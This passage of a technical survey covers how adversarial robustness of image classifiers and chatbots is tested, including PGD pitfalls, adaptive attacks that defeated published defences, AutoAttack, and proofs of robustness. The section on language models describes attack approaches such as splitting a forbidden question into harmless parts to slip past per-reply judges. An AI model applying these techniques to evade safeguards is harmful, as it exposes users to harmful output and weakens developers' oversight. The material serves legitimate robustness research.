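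That test partly measures the effect of size, because the two repetitive sets differ mainly in the number of copies. Comparing the varied set with the larger repetitive one is more informative, since a criterion that merely counted inputs would rank the repetitive set higher. In the printed scores, the varied set scored higher in 51 of the 55 cases. Two of the four exceptions were ties in which neuron coverage at a low threshold had reached 99.9% or 100%. The other two came from the version of NLC whose score depends on the order of the tests.

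To test variety between classes, Ren's group compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. The criteria ranked the three sets correctly in 30 of 33 cases. With BERT, a 2018 language model, and a threshold of 0.75, neuron coverage was 59.0% for the first set, 67.5% for the second and 83.0% for the third. Results were similar for models with 110 million to 7 billion weights. The largest dates from 2023, so the pattern may not hold in current models.

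Coverage stops being a good sign of variety when a search tries to increase it. Harel-Canada and colleagues began every suite with equal numbers of images from each class and measured how evenly the model's answers were spread after the attack. For this they used Pielou's evenness, a measure from ecology:

J = −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ / ln S

Here pᵢ is the share of predictions that fall in class i, and S is the number of classes. J measures evenness. It is 1 when the model predicts every class equally often and 0 when it always predicts the same one. Only three of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and evenness, and 21 showed a negative correlation. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search for higher coverage shifts images towards those classes.

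Raising coverage also made the images look less natural. On two standard scores for computer-generated pictures, coverage was negatively related to naturalness in 44 of 64 results. High coverage suggests variety in a test set collected for other reasons, but a program that maximises coverage can reach the same score with strange images that the model assigns to only a few classes.

### The case for coverage

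Defenders of coverage can reply that these experiments judge it by the wrong standard, because coverage measures how varied the tests are, and finding faults is a job for attacks. For several criteria, there is evidence that coverage does measure variety. Ming Yan and colleagues propose using neuron coverage or a similar criterion to guide a search within one class at a time, then using surprise coverage once the failures are diverse enough. In a small trial on LeNet-5, coverage-guided search found more failures from 200 seeds when the seeds came from few classes. However, the trial compared different seeds under the same guidance, so it does not show how a search without coverage would have done.

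Coverage is less useful as a measure of variety when the inputs have labels, because anyone can count the classes without looking inside the network. For unlabeled texts, Ren and colleagues suggest using coverage to choose which ones people should label first, but they did not compare it with measures that take less computation, such as how much the texts differ in wording. Even if coverage measured variety reliably, varied inputs can still miss the few directions in which an attack succeeds.

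Another defence of coverage is that adversarial inputs are a narrow class of fault, and a criterion that misses tiny pixel changes could still detect a driving network's failure in fog. The retraining results give this some support, because the coverage-guided tool found that models hardened against PGD still failed on rotated, blurred or brightened images, which lie outside PGD's declared attack set. But the tool found these failures because of its transformations, not its coverage guidance. When Yang and colleagues compared failures from the same tool, retraining on those that added coverage improved the model no more than retraining on those that did not. The experiments provide much less evidence about faults that no alteration of a seed would reveal, such as failures on a kind of road missing from the training data.

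Correlations between coverage and failures can depend heavily on how researchers build their test sets, as Ming Yan's results for two similar steering networks show. When the failing inputs came from DeepXplore's lighting changes, neuron coverage had a correlation of −0.76 with the share of failures on one network and 0.80 on the other. When they came from covering part of the image instead, the correlation on the first network was 0.65. A negative correlation in one study is therefore poor evidence that coverage does harm.

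The same instability counts against using coverage to support a claim of robustness. A developer who reports 95% coverage does not know which alterations an attacker will choose, and so cannot know whether coverage would rise or fall with the failures that matter. The objection that a correlation may depend on the choice of test sets does not apply to the attack that Shenao Yan and colleagues constrained to leave coverage unchanged. That attack almost always succeeded, which is not a correlation, and different test sets would not remove the failures it found.

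## Experiments with stronger attacks and wider attack sets

The attack that found failures without changing coverage was a version of projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common way to search a ball. Developers often report a model's accuracy under PGD as its robustness. Several groups have since measured the search gap directly by attacking the same models in the same balls with better searches. Other researchers measured part of the scope gap by keeping the model and changing the attack set.

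### How projected gradient descent works and fails

For an L∞ ball of radius ε, PGD takes these steps:

1. Start at a random point in the ball around the seed.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss L, a number that grows as the model becomes less confident in the correct label y.
3. Move every pixel value by a step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than ε from the seed, move it back to the limit.
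5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

In symbols, with Proj_B standing for step 4,

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj_B(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵢ, y)))

A badly chosen step size can ruin the search. Ten steps of ε/10 move a pixel by at most ε in total. If the pixel's random starting point is at one edge of the ball, ten steps take it only as far as the middle, and it never reaches the other edge. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found these settings in the evaluation of a defence that combines several networks and trains them to differ in how they score the wrong classes. Its designers had reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value could change by 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels. Tramèr's group improved the attack in stages:

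| Attack on the same network, in the same ball | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A second attack added, which starts from a distant misclassified image and moves towards the seed | 5% |
| Second attack repeated a few times | 0% |

The defence appeared robust only because the original attack failed to find adversarial examples that existed. Running the attack with more and larger steps removed most of the reported robustness, without any new insight into the defence.

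The loss function can also stop the search. PGD normally uses cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The gradient of this loss is proportional to 1 − p if a sigmoid turns the classifier's score into a probability. In the earlier worked example with 784 pixels, the seed scores 2, so p is 0.881. Multiplying all the weights by 10 changes none of the classifier's answers, so every adversarial input still works. But the seed now scores 20 and p is about 0.999999998, which rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move.

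In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found the same fault in a real CIFAR-10 network that labelled 81.3% of ordinary images correctly. A gradient attack using cross-entropy loss left its accuracy at 79.7%, which made the network look almost immune. The same attack reduced accuracy to 41.2% when it used a loss that ignores the scale of the network's output scores.

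### Re-evaluations of published defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). The designers had argued that each defence withstood an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they made the gradient useless for the search but left adversarial inputs in the ball. New attacks within the designers' limits defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

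Athalye's group relied mainly on two techniques. Some defences clean up or re-encode an image before classifying it, using an operation that has no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real operation when computing the model's answer but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, often by treating the image as unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step but accurate enough for the attack to work over many steps. Other defences alter the image at random before each classification, so a gradient computed for one alteration may not suit the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many alterations. The designers of one such defence, which randomly resizes and pads the image, had dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye's group ran one, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

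By 2020 designers tested nearly all new defences with an adaptive attack, one designed against that particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and got past every one. The table combines cases from both studies in which the reported and re-measured accuracies refer to the same limit on how much an attack can change the input.

| Defence | Re-evaluated | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after the new attack |
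|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encode each pixel as a row of on/off values, with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Move the image towards more typical ones before classifying | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Keep only the largest activations in each layer, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Combine networks through an error-correcting code | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Average the answers over blends with other images | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |
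| Delete random pixels and reconstruct them, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 32% |
| Give each class its own adversarially trained detector | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

Four of these rows include adversarial training, which attacks the network while it is learning and trains it to label the attacked images correctly. The 2018 study tested adversarial training on its own, and the strongest attack left it with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which did not contradict its designers' claims. All four defences that combine it with something else did worse than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the defence that deletes pixels did worse because the attack used in training was too weak to find the worst inputs, so the network never learned to handle them. An extra component can therefore make a network less robust even when it raises the network's measured robustness.

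These two studies do not show what share of all defences fail. Athalye and colleagues covered nearly every eligible defence at one conference, but Tramèr's group picked theirs to illustrate different strategies, and when two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. Still, independent reviewers had accepted all of them. The failures have different causes, and Tramèr's group stress that no single attack would have defeated all thirteen.

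### What a successful or an unsuccessful attack shows

To refute a claim that the model is correct throughout the declared attack set, a successful attack must use an altered image from inside that set. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that claims robustness only up to a certain L2 distance. Fooling it with a change that is small under L∞ but exceeds the L2 limit does not refute the claim, though it is useful research because it shows that the defence may have little practical value.

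An unsuccessful attack shows that one search, with one loss and one budget, found nothing. How much that is worth depends on whether the search was working, and Athalye and colleagues list symptoms of one that was not:

- A single gradient step finds more failures than many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one with it.
- Random sampling finds failures in the ball where the gradient attack finds none.
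- The attack still fails on some images when it may change them without limit.
- A much larger ball does not produce many more failures.

The fourth symptom, accuracy that remains when the attack has no limit, is the easiest to interpret. An attacker with no limit could replace the whole image with a picture of something else, so any remaining accuracy must come from a fault in the search. One of the thirteen defences kept nearly 40% accuracy when each pixel could change by half the brightness range. Its designers argued that they had not masked the gradient, because accuracy fell as the limit grew. Tramèr's group concluded that they had, because accuracy never reached zero, and traced the problem to a numerically unstable chain of logarithms in the code.

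A search can also fail because few successful attacks remain to be found, as researchers argued for the detectors in the last row of the table. The new attack reduced accuracy to 37%. Doubling the number of steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered it by only about one more percentage point. The detectors were ordinary networks with nothing that should disturb a gradient, and the attack was simple. Tramèr and colleagues therefore thought a much lower figure unlikely, but acknowledged that their evaluation remained empirical without a certificate.

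### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for each defence takes expert work, and designers may not try hard enough to break their own defences. Croce and Hein proposed a standard test called AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a seed as failed if any of them succeeds. Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs. It begins with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the ball. At set intervals, it checks whether fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or whether the best result has stopped improving. If either is true, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.

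One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that compares differences between the scores z that the network computes before turning them into probabilities:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 10 gives −20/40, which is also −0.5, so the rescaling that stopped PGD doesn't affect this loss. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error. It doesn't use gradients, so a defence can't stop it by masking them.

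Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models whose answers involve no randomness. Accuracy was lower than the designers had reported for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, including eight where it was more than 30. It was 10 points or less for the other 36, and an early adversarially trained network lost only three, from 47% to 44%. Readers could not tell from a model's reported accuracy alone how large its search gap was.

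The mixture of attacks matters because each attack can miss weaknesses that others find. On one CIFAR-10 model, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.5% accuracy and Square Attack left 35.8%, while Auto-PGD with the other loss reduced accuracy to zero. A fixed set of attacks can also miss weaknesses. AutoAttack left 18.5% accuracy on a network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Tramèr's group attacked the same defence, possibly on a slightly different network, by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, and left 0.16%. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack, which they developed, as a minimal test for new defences, and Tramèr and colleagues maintain that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

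RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, deals with this disagreement by restricting which models may enter. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, must always give the same answer for the same image, and must not run an optimisation loop to produce that answer. Defences with provable guarantees can be exempt. These rules exclude many models on which standard attacks give misleading results. The organisers also accept adaptive attacks from outsiders and aim to list the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated. A RobustBench score is therefore more trustworthy than one measured by a model's own designers, but it gives little information about how AutoAttack would perform on excluded models.

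*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled the results for all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are harder than CIFAR-10 because they have many more classes.

| Images and declared set | Models | Mean accuracy, ordinary images | Mean accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ up to 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 up to 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
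| CIFAR-100, L∞ up to 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞ up to 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The best model in the first row reaches 93.6% on ordinary images and 75.28% under attack, so attacks change its answer on about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. The best comparable result in Croce and Hein's 2020 study was 59.5%, so accuracy under attack has improved, although the newest CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's count date from 2024. Each figure for accuracy under attack is the share of seeds for which known attacks found no adversarial example, so the true accuracy in the ball cannot be higher.

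Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary inputs. The best CIFAR-10 classifier without adversarial training reaches 99.5%, almost six points above the most robust model. Bunzel also compared the robust models with undefended networks of the same or a closely related design, which is fairer because the 99.5% classifier may owe its lead to a better design. In that comparison, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points in the first row of the table and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. These averages are approximate because many designs had no published figure, so Bunzel had to use a related network.

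### The same model under other attack sets

The first two rows of that table use different balls around the same images, and neither ball contains the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8/255, the L∞ limit, gives an L2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the L2 limit but is almost 16 times the L∞ limit. A model can therefore pass a thorough search of one ball and still fail in the other. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points across distance measures for ten RobustBench models.

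Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, went further from the usual balls. They adversarially trained 48 networks on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, then tested them with attacks that the training had not included. Six attacks made up this unforeseen set:

- L1, which limits the sum of all pixel changes
- Elastic, which warps the image
- JPEG, which alters the compressed form of the picture
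- Fog
- Snow
- Gabor, which covers the picture with patterned noise

Pei and colleagues listed snow and rain among the distortions for which a usable gradient is hard to compute. Kang's group wrote versions of fog and snow with usable gradients, so that an attack could adjust the weather to cause errors. These optimised versions caused the classifiers to make confident mistakes, while random fog and snow had little effect. The most damaging snowfall was lighter than the random one, so a driving model that passes a test with thousands of random snow scenes may still fail in a scene with lighter snow.

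Raw accuracy is hard to compare across attacks, because a little fog and a little warping need not be equally difficult. Kang and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy by the best accuracy that adversarial training against that particular attack achieved, with both summed over six strengths εₖ:

score(A) = 100 · Σₖ accuracy(A, εₖ) / Σₖ best accuracy(A, εₖ)

A model scores 50 if it averages 30% accuracy where a specially trained model averages 60%. In the table below, the first column of figures shows ordinary accuracy in per cent, and the other columns show these scores. The training limits are measured on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

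| Training | Ordinary images | L∞ attack | L2 attack | Mean of six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, up to 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, up to 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, up to 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, up to 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Even modest L∞ training tripled the score on unforeseen attacks, so training inside a ball also helps outside it. This supports studying small balls as a step towards robustness against a wider set of attacks. But the benefit peaks at a low training limit. Raising the limit from 4 to 16 improved the L∞ score by 17 points and lowered the other three figures. Ranking these networks by L∞ robustness alone would put the one trained up to 16 first, although the L2-trained network is better on ordinary images and much better against the unforeseen attacks.

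Similarly, in the retraining experiment on house numbers, training against PGD reduced the network's accuracy on images from a tool that rotates, shifts and brightens them. Kang's group found that adding more attacks to the training set did not easily improve robustness to attacks still left out. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists the same weakness among the reasons why no current defence is satisfactory for deployed models that handle both images and text.

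The six extra attacks are still a sample, and Kang's group say the set is not exhaustive. Good results on them would show that a defence withstands some changes its designers did not train for. The experiments can show that a scope gap exists and that it differs between models with similar scores in the ball, but they cannot measure its full size, because nobody has a list of everything an attacker might do.

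### When the true class changes inside the ball

A declared set can also be too broad, including images that no longer match the seed's label. The usual test gives every image in the ball that label and counts any other answer as an error. If the change has turned a picture of a horse into something that people no longer see as a horse, the test still marks a model right only if it answers "horse".

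Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined how often attacks change CIFAR-10 images so much that the original label no longer fits. They trained a network that reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, then showed people images that had fooled it. From this small study they estimated that this happens to about 10% of attacked images, and that people would score only about 90% on the benchmark. If the estimate is right, roughly 10 of the network's 26 percentage points of error come from images on which people also disagree with the label.

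The same researchers measured how robustness improves with larger networks, more training images and better artificial images. Their fitted curves level off near 90%, about where they placed human performance. Even with unlimited data, reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then in use. Both the 90% ceiling and the computing estimate are extrapolated from far smaller training runs, and a better training method could change the amount of computation needed. The match with human performance may also be partly a coincidence, because few people were tested.

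AutoAttack searches for the images that most confuse one network, so the 10% figure does not mean that a tenth of each ball consists of mislabelled images. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on robust networks are more likely to fool people than attacks on ordinary ones. A robust network depends more on features that people also use, so an attack has to alter those features to succeed. Changed labels should therefore become a bigger problem for the benchmark as models improve. CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 by 32 pixels, and some are hard to recognise even before an attack.

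Other attack sets more obviously include changes that alter the correct label. One of the thirteen defences in Tramèr's study was reported to keep more than 75% accuracy on MNIST digits after an attacker had changed any 55 pixels. Earlier research had shown that changing 25 well-chosen pixels is enough to make people read a different digit, so a classifier that robust would ignore changes that turn one digit into another. The reported robustness was false, since the study's new attack typically needed to change only about 15 pixels, the same as for an undefended network.

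Bartoldson's group conclude that attacks should be allowed to produce only images that still fit their label. That would make the scores more meaningful, but somebody would have to judge each image, which the ball was meant to avoid. Label changes also affect certificates, which prove that a model's answer stays the same throughout a ball. If the true class changes within the ball, a certified model must misclassify some of the images in it.

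### Attack sets for language models

An image benchmark can state its declared set of attacks in one line. For chatbots, Rando and colleagues observed that the permitted prompts are usually unlimited, and the 2026 version of their paper adds that "any prompt that produces harmful content" is not a workable definition. A user who asks the model to repeat a harmful text gets harmful output, but they already had the text, so the output reveals no new weakness. Some attackers can also retrain a downloaded model or delete parts of it, and these attacks cannot be described as a set of inputs. Researchers have not agreed on which of these cases should count as attacks.

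A chatbot's failures are hard to define. An image test compares the answer with the seed's label, but a chatbot writes free text, and someone must decide whether it is harmful. Researchers commonly use another language model as the judge, or oracle. These judges sometimes disagree with people, can themselves be attacked, and in many implementations count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is useless. If a defence filters output with a model similar to the judge, both will tend to miss the same harmful replies, and the defence will look almost perfect.

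Limiting the prompts would not make the search easy. If an attacker may only add 20 tokens to a fixed request, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts, far fewer than the 10³⁷⁸⁰ images in the ball around a small colour picture. The ball is still easier to search, because pixel values can change by small amounts in the direction of a gradient, while a token can only be replaced with a different token. Rando and colleagues describe gradient-guided search over text as close to random search, and report that people still find stronger attacks by hand than automated methods do. An unsuccessful automated attack on a chatbot is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than an unsuccessful AutoAttack run on an image classifier. In 2025, researchers re-evaluated published language-model defences with adaptive attacks and got past most of them, as had happened with image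 defences.

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their pessimism. One is that the field now looks less successful because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could have defined a small attack set for text, such as prefixes of a fixed length, and chose not to. This is a fair description of the choice, but they reply that a field unable to solve carefully limited problems has little hope of solving unlimited ones. They recommend that each paper say whether it demonstrates a real danger or studies a well-defined problem.

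An attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless ones and combine a chatbot's answers afterwards. A test that judges each reply separately will pass them all, because no single reply breaks the rule. This counts against another objection, that chatbots should be easier to secure than image classifiers because a harmful answer is wrong in every context, while a classifier must still tell cats from dogs.

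Developers can also point out that newer models are harder to attack and that filters around a model block many harmful replies. Rando's group accept that this protects users and that average behaviour may be improving. They doubt that the worst case has improved much, since most models still produce harmful text under a determined attack. They also warn that layered, undisclosed filters, which companies may change without notice, prevent outsiders from running the kind of adaptive test that exposed weaknesses in the image defences. A drop in successful attacks on such a system could mean that fewer harmful prompts work, or only that researchers have more trouble finding them.

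## Proofs over a whole region and estimates of failure rates

A failed attack leaves open whether another attack would succeed. A proof can settle this for the declared attack set, because it works with ranges of inputs and so covers every point in the set at once. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) separates these yes-or-no guarantees from statistical ones, which come with a margin of error. Random sampling can give a statistical guarantee for a network of any size, but the guarantee holds only for inputs drawn at random.

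### Bounds that cover every point

A made-up network with two inputs and one hidden neuron shows how such a proof works. It answers "car" when this score is above zero:

score = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − 0.1

At the seed (0.5, 0.5) the score is 0.4. In the L∞ ball of radius 0.1, each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The sum 2x₁ − x₂ is smallest when x₁ is 0.4 and x₂ is 0.6, which gives 0.2, and largest when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.4, which gives 0.8. ReLU leaves both values unchanged, so the score lies between 0.1 and 0.7. Since the score is always positive, this proves that the network answers "car" for every input in the ball. In a deeper network the tool passes the ranges from layer to layer in the same way, and this takes only a few times as long as running the network on one input.

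At radius 0.2, the inputs range from 0.3 to 0.7 and the sum from −0.1 to 1.1. ReLU raises the lower end to zero, so the score lies between −0.1 and 1.0, and the proof fails. The network does make a mistake in this region, because the score at (0.3, 0.7) is −0.1, but a negative bound alone would not have shown that.

Bounds can also be too loose to prove something true. Take a second network:

score = 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

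Around the same seed with radius 0.2, both differences lie between −0.4 and 0.4, so each neuron outputs between 0 and 0.4. Subtracting both maximums gives a lower bound of −0.3, which is too low to prove the ball safe. The ball is in fact safe, because the two differences can't both be positive. The neurons are therefore never on together, and the true minimum is 0.1. Interval bounds miss this because they treat the two neurons as if they varied independently.

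Splitting the ball into two cases fixes the proof. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second neuron outputs zero and the first at most 0.4, so the score is at least 0.1. If x₁ is smaller, the same bound holds with the two neurons swapped. This requires a second calculation, and each additional neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases.

Tighter bounds avoid some of the splitting. When d = x₁ − x₂ is between −0.4 and 0.4, ReLU(d) is at most 0.5d + 0.2 and ReLU(−d) is at most −0.5d + 0.2. These bounds add up to 0.4, so the score is at least 0.1, and the proof needs no case splits. The verifier α,β-CROWN carries linear bounds like these through the network, adjusts their slopes by gradient steps, and splits any cases the bounds don't settle.

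### Why exact answers can take so long

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) state in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterexample, but finding one or ruling one out is hard.

Turning logic puzzles into networks shows where the difficulty comes from. Let each input stand for a variable that should be 0 (false) or 1 (true). The clause "a or not b or c" can become the neuron

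ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Other neurons can reject values in between: for inputs from 0 to 1, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at 0 and at 1. Asking whether some input makes all these outputs zero is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was always fast would solve every such puzzle fast, and decades of research have not produced a method that does.

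Splitting every neuron in a network of n neurons gives up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues worked on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that tell unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, so the worst case is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Their tool, Reluplex, splits a neuron only when it cannot make progress otherwise, and it often needed to split only about a tenth of them. One property they tested was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold if another aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks, taking an average of 2.7 hours each, and ran out of time on the other four.

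Proofs also take longer for a larger radius, because more neurons can switch on or off within it. At one of five test points on an ACAS Xu network, a proof took 6 seconds for radius 0.01, 22 minutes for 0.05, and four hours for 0.1.

### What verifiers could settle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools could answer all 186 standard ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The competition also measured what splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that looks for a counterexample with PGD and then tries linear bounds without splitting, proved 54 of the ACAS Xu properties, while α,β-CROWN, which does split, proved 139.

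α,β-CROWN won, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The total of 94% looks better than it should, because nearly a third of the instances concern sentence classifiers with only 128 hidden neurons. Results on larger networks were more uneven:

| Network | Weights | Inputs covered | Average time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
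| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 116 seconds | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Balls around test images | 100 seconds | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Balls around test images | 100 seconds | 88.5% |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | L∞ up to 1/255 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | From one changed pixel to all values | 20 minutes | 100% |

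A year earlier, the same tool settled 64.5% of the CIFAR-100 instances, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Some of the gain may come from testing on different images.

The number of weights doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 instances are easier because they let only a few pixels change. The transformers are the hardest despite being tiny, because they multiply and normalise values in ways that are difficult to bound tightly with straight lines. LLaMA-7B, the language model from the coverage experiments, has about 90,000 times as many weights as the larger transformer in the table. The shares also depend on how the images were selected. For the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer rows, the designers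 had removed images that simple bounds could prove, so the tools would do better on a random sample.

Developers can make proofs easier by training a network so that its bounds stay tight, a method known as certified training. Konstantin Kaulen trained six such classifiers for the 2026 competition and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Four of them give the range of results:

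| Images and L∞ limit | Correct on ordinary images | Proved correct in the whole ball | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The true accuracy under the best possible attack lies between the proved share and the sum of the last two columns. For the 8/255 network, that range is 35.5% to 36.8%, so hardly any search gap remains. For the two networks at 2/255, the ranges overlap, so these results don't show which is more robust. The undecided images alone took about 35 days of computing across all six networks.

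The network certified at the 8/255 limit gets 57.2% of ordinary images right, compared with 93.6% for the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard at the same limit. Requiring proof therefore reduces ordinary accuracy by more than a third. The RobustBench model may well be more robust, but its accuracy under attack has not been proven.

Proofs can also cover some changes other than pixel changes. One benchmark covers small movements of a camera in a room, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 instances, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. For the sentence classifiers, a language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks a box that contains the numbers for a set of rewordings. The box may include points that correspond to no sentence and miss rewordings that nobody thought of. The proof covers only the small classifier that takes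 these numbers as input, not the language model.

Every certificate holds only around its seed input. Katz and colleagues tried to remove this limit by comparing two copies of a network on any two inputs that differ slightly. This doubles the number of neurons to analyze, and the bounds are looser because the inputs are no longer confined to a small region. They succeeded only on small networks.

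### Mistakes in the verifiers

A proof is reliable only if the program that produces it is. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one wrong or unsupported result from eight of the thirteen tools, including one from α,β-CROWN. Some were harmless errors, such as a bug that garbled one tool's counterexamples. Others are harder to judge. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while no other tool managed more than 61.5%. ACT may have found a better method, but this benchmark has little chance of exposing a false proof because its designers had removed the images on which PGD found an adversarial input. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported results elsewhere.

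One benchmark, built to catch such errors, contains planted counterexamples that gradient attacks rarely find. SuperSimple's PGD search found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45 in 60 instances. This is direct evidence that verifiers can find counterexamples that a standard attack misses, though α,β-CROWN's one recorded error also occurred on this benchmark.

Rounding causes subtler problems, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round at every step and different machines round differently. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one machine but not on another. The 2026 organisers responded by rerunning every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If a counterexample failed by no more than 0.0001, the tool that produced it kept its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. In the longer term, the organisers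 want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Such checks matter more as verifiers become easier to build. The runner-up, vibecheck, had no recorded errors, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

### Guarantees from a vote on noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier on top of an ordinary one. It adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise on each value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no change with an L2 length below R can alter the vote, where

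R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the values are 2.326 and −2.326, so with σ = 0.5, R is 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst case. Among all networks that classify 99% of the noisy copies as "cat", the easiest to attack has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image a distance r towards that boundary lowers the share of "cat" votes to Φ(2.326 − r/σ), which reaches one half at r = 1.16 when σ is 0.5. Every other network with the same initial share keeps at least as many "cat" votes after a change of the same size, so the proof doesn't require knowing the network's layers or weights. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula cannot be improved without that knowledge.

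If a change is spread evenly over a large image, a radius of 1.16 allows very little change to each value. A standard ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so the guarantee covers a change of about three quarters of one brightness level in each. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, it covers about five levels, which is below the usual limit of eight.

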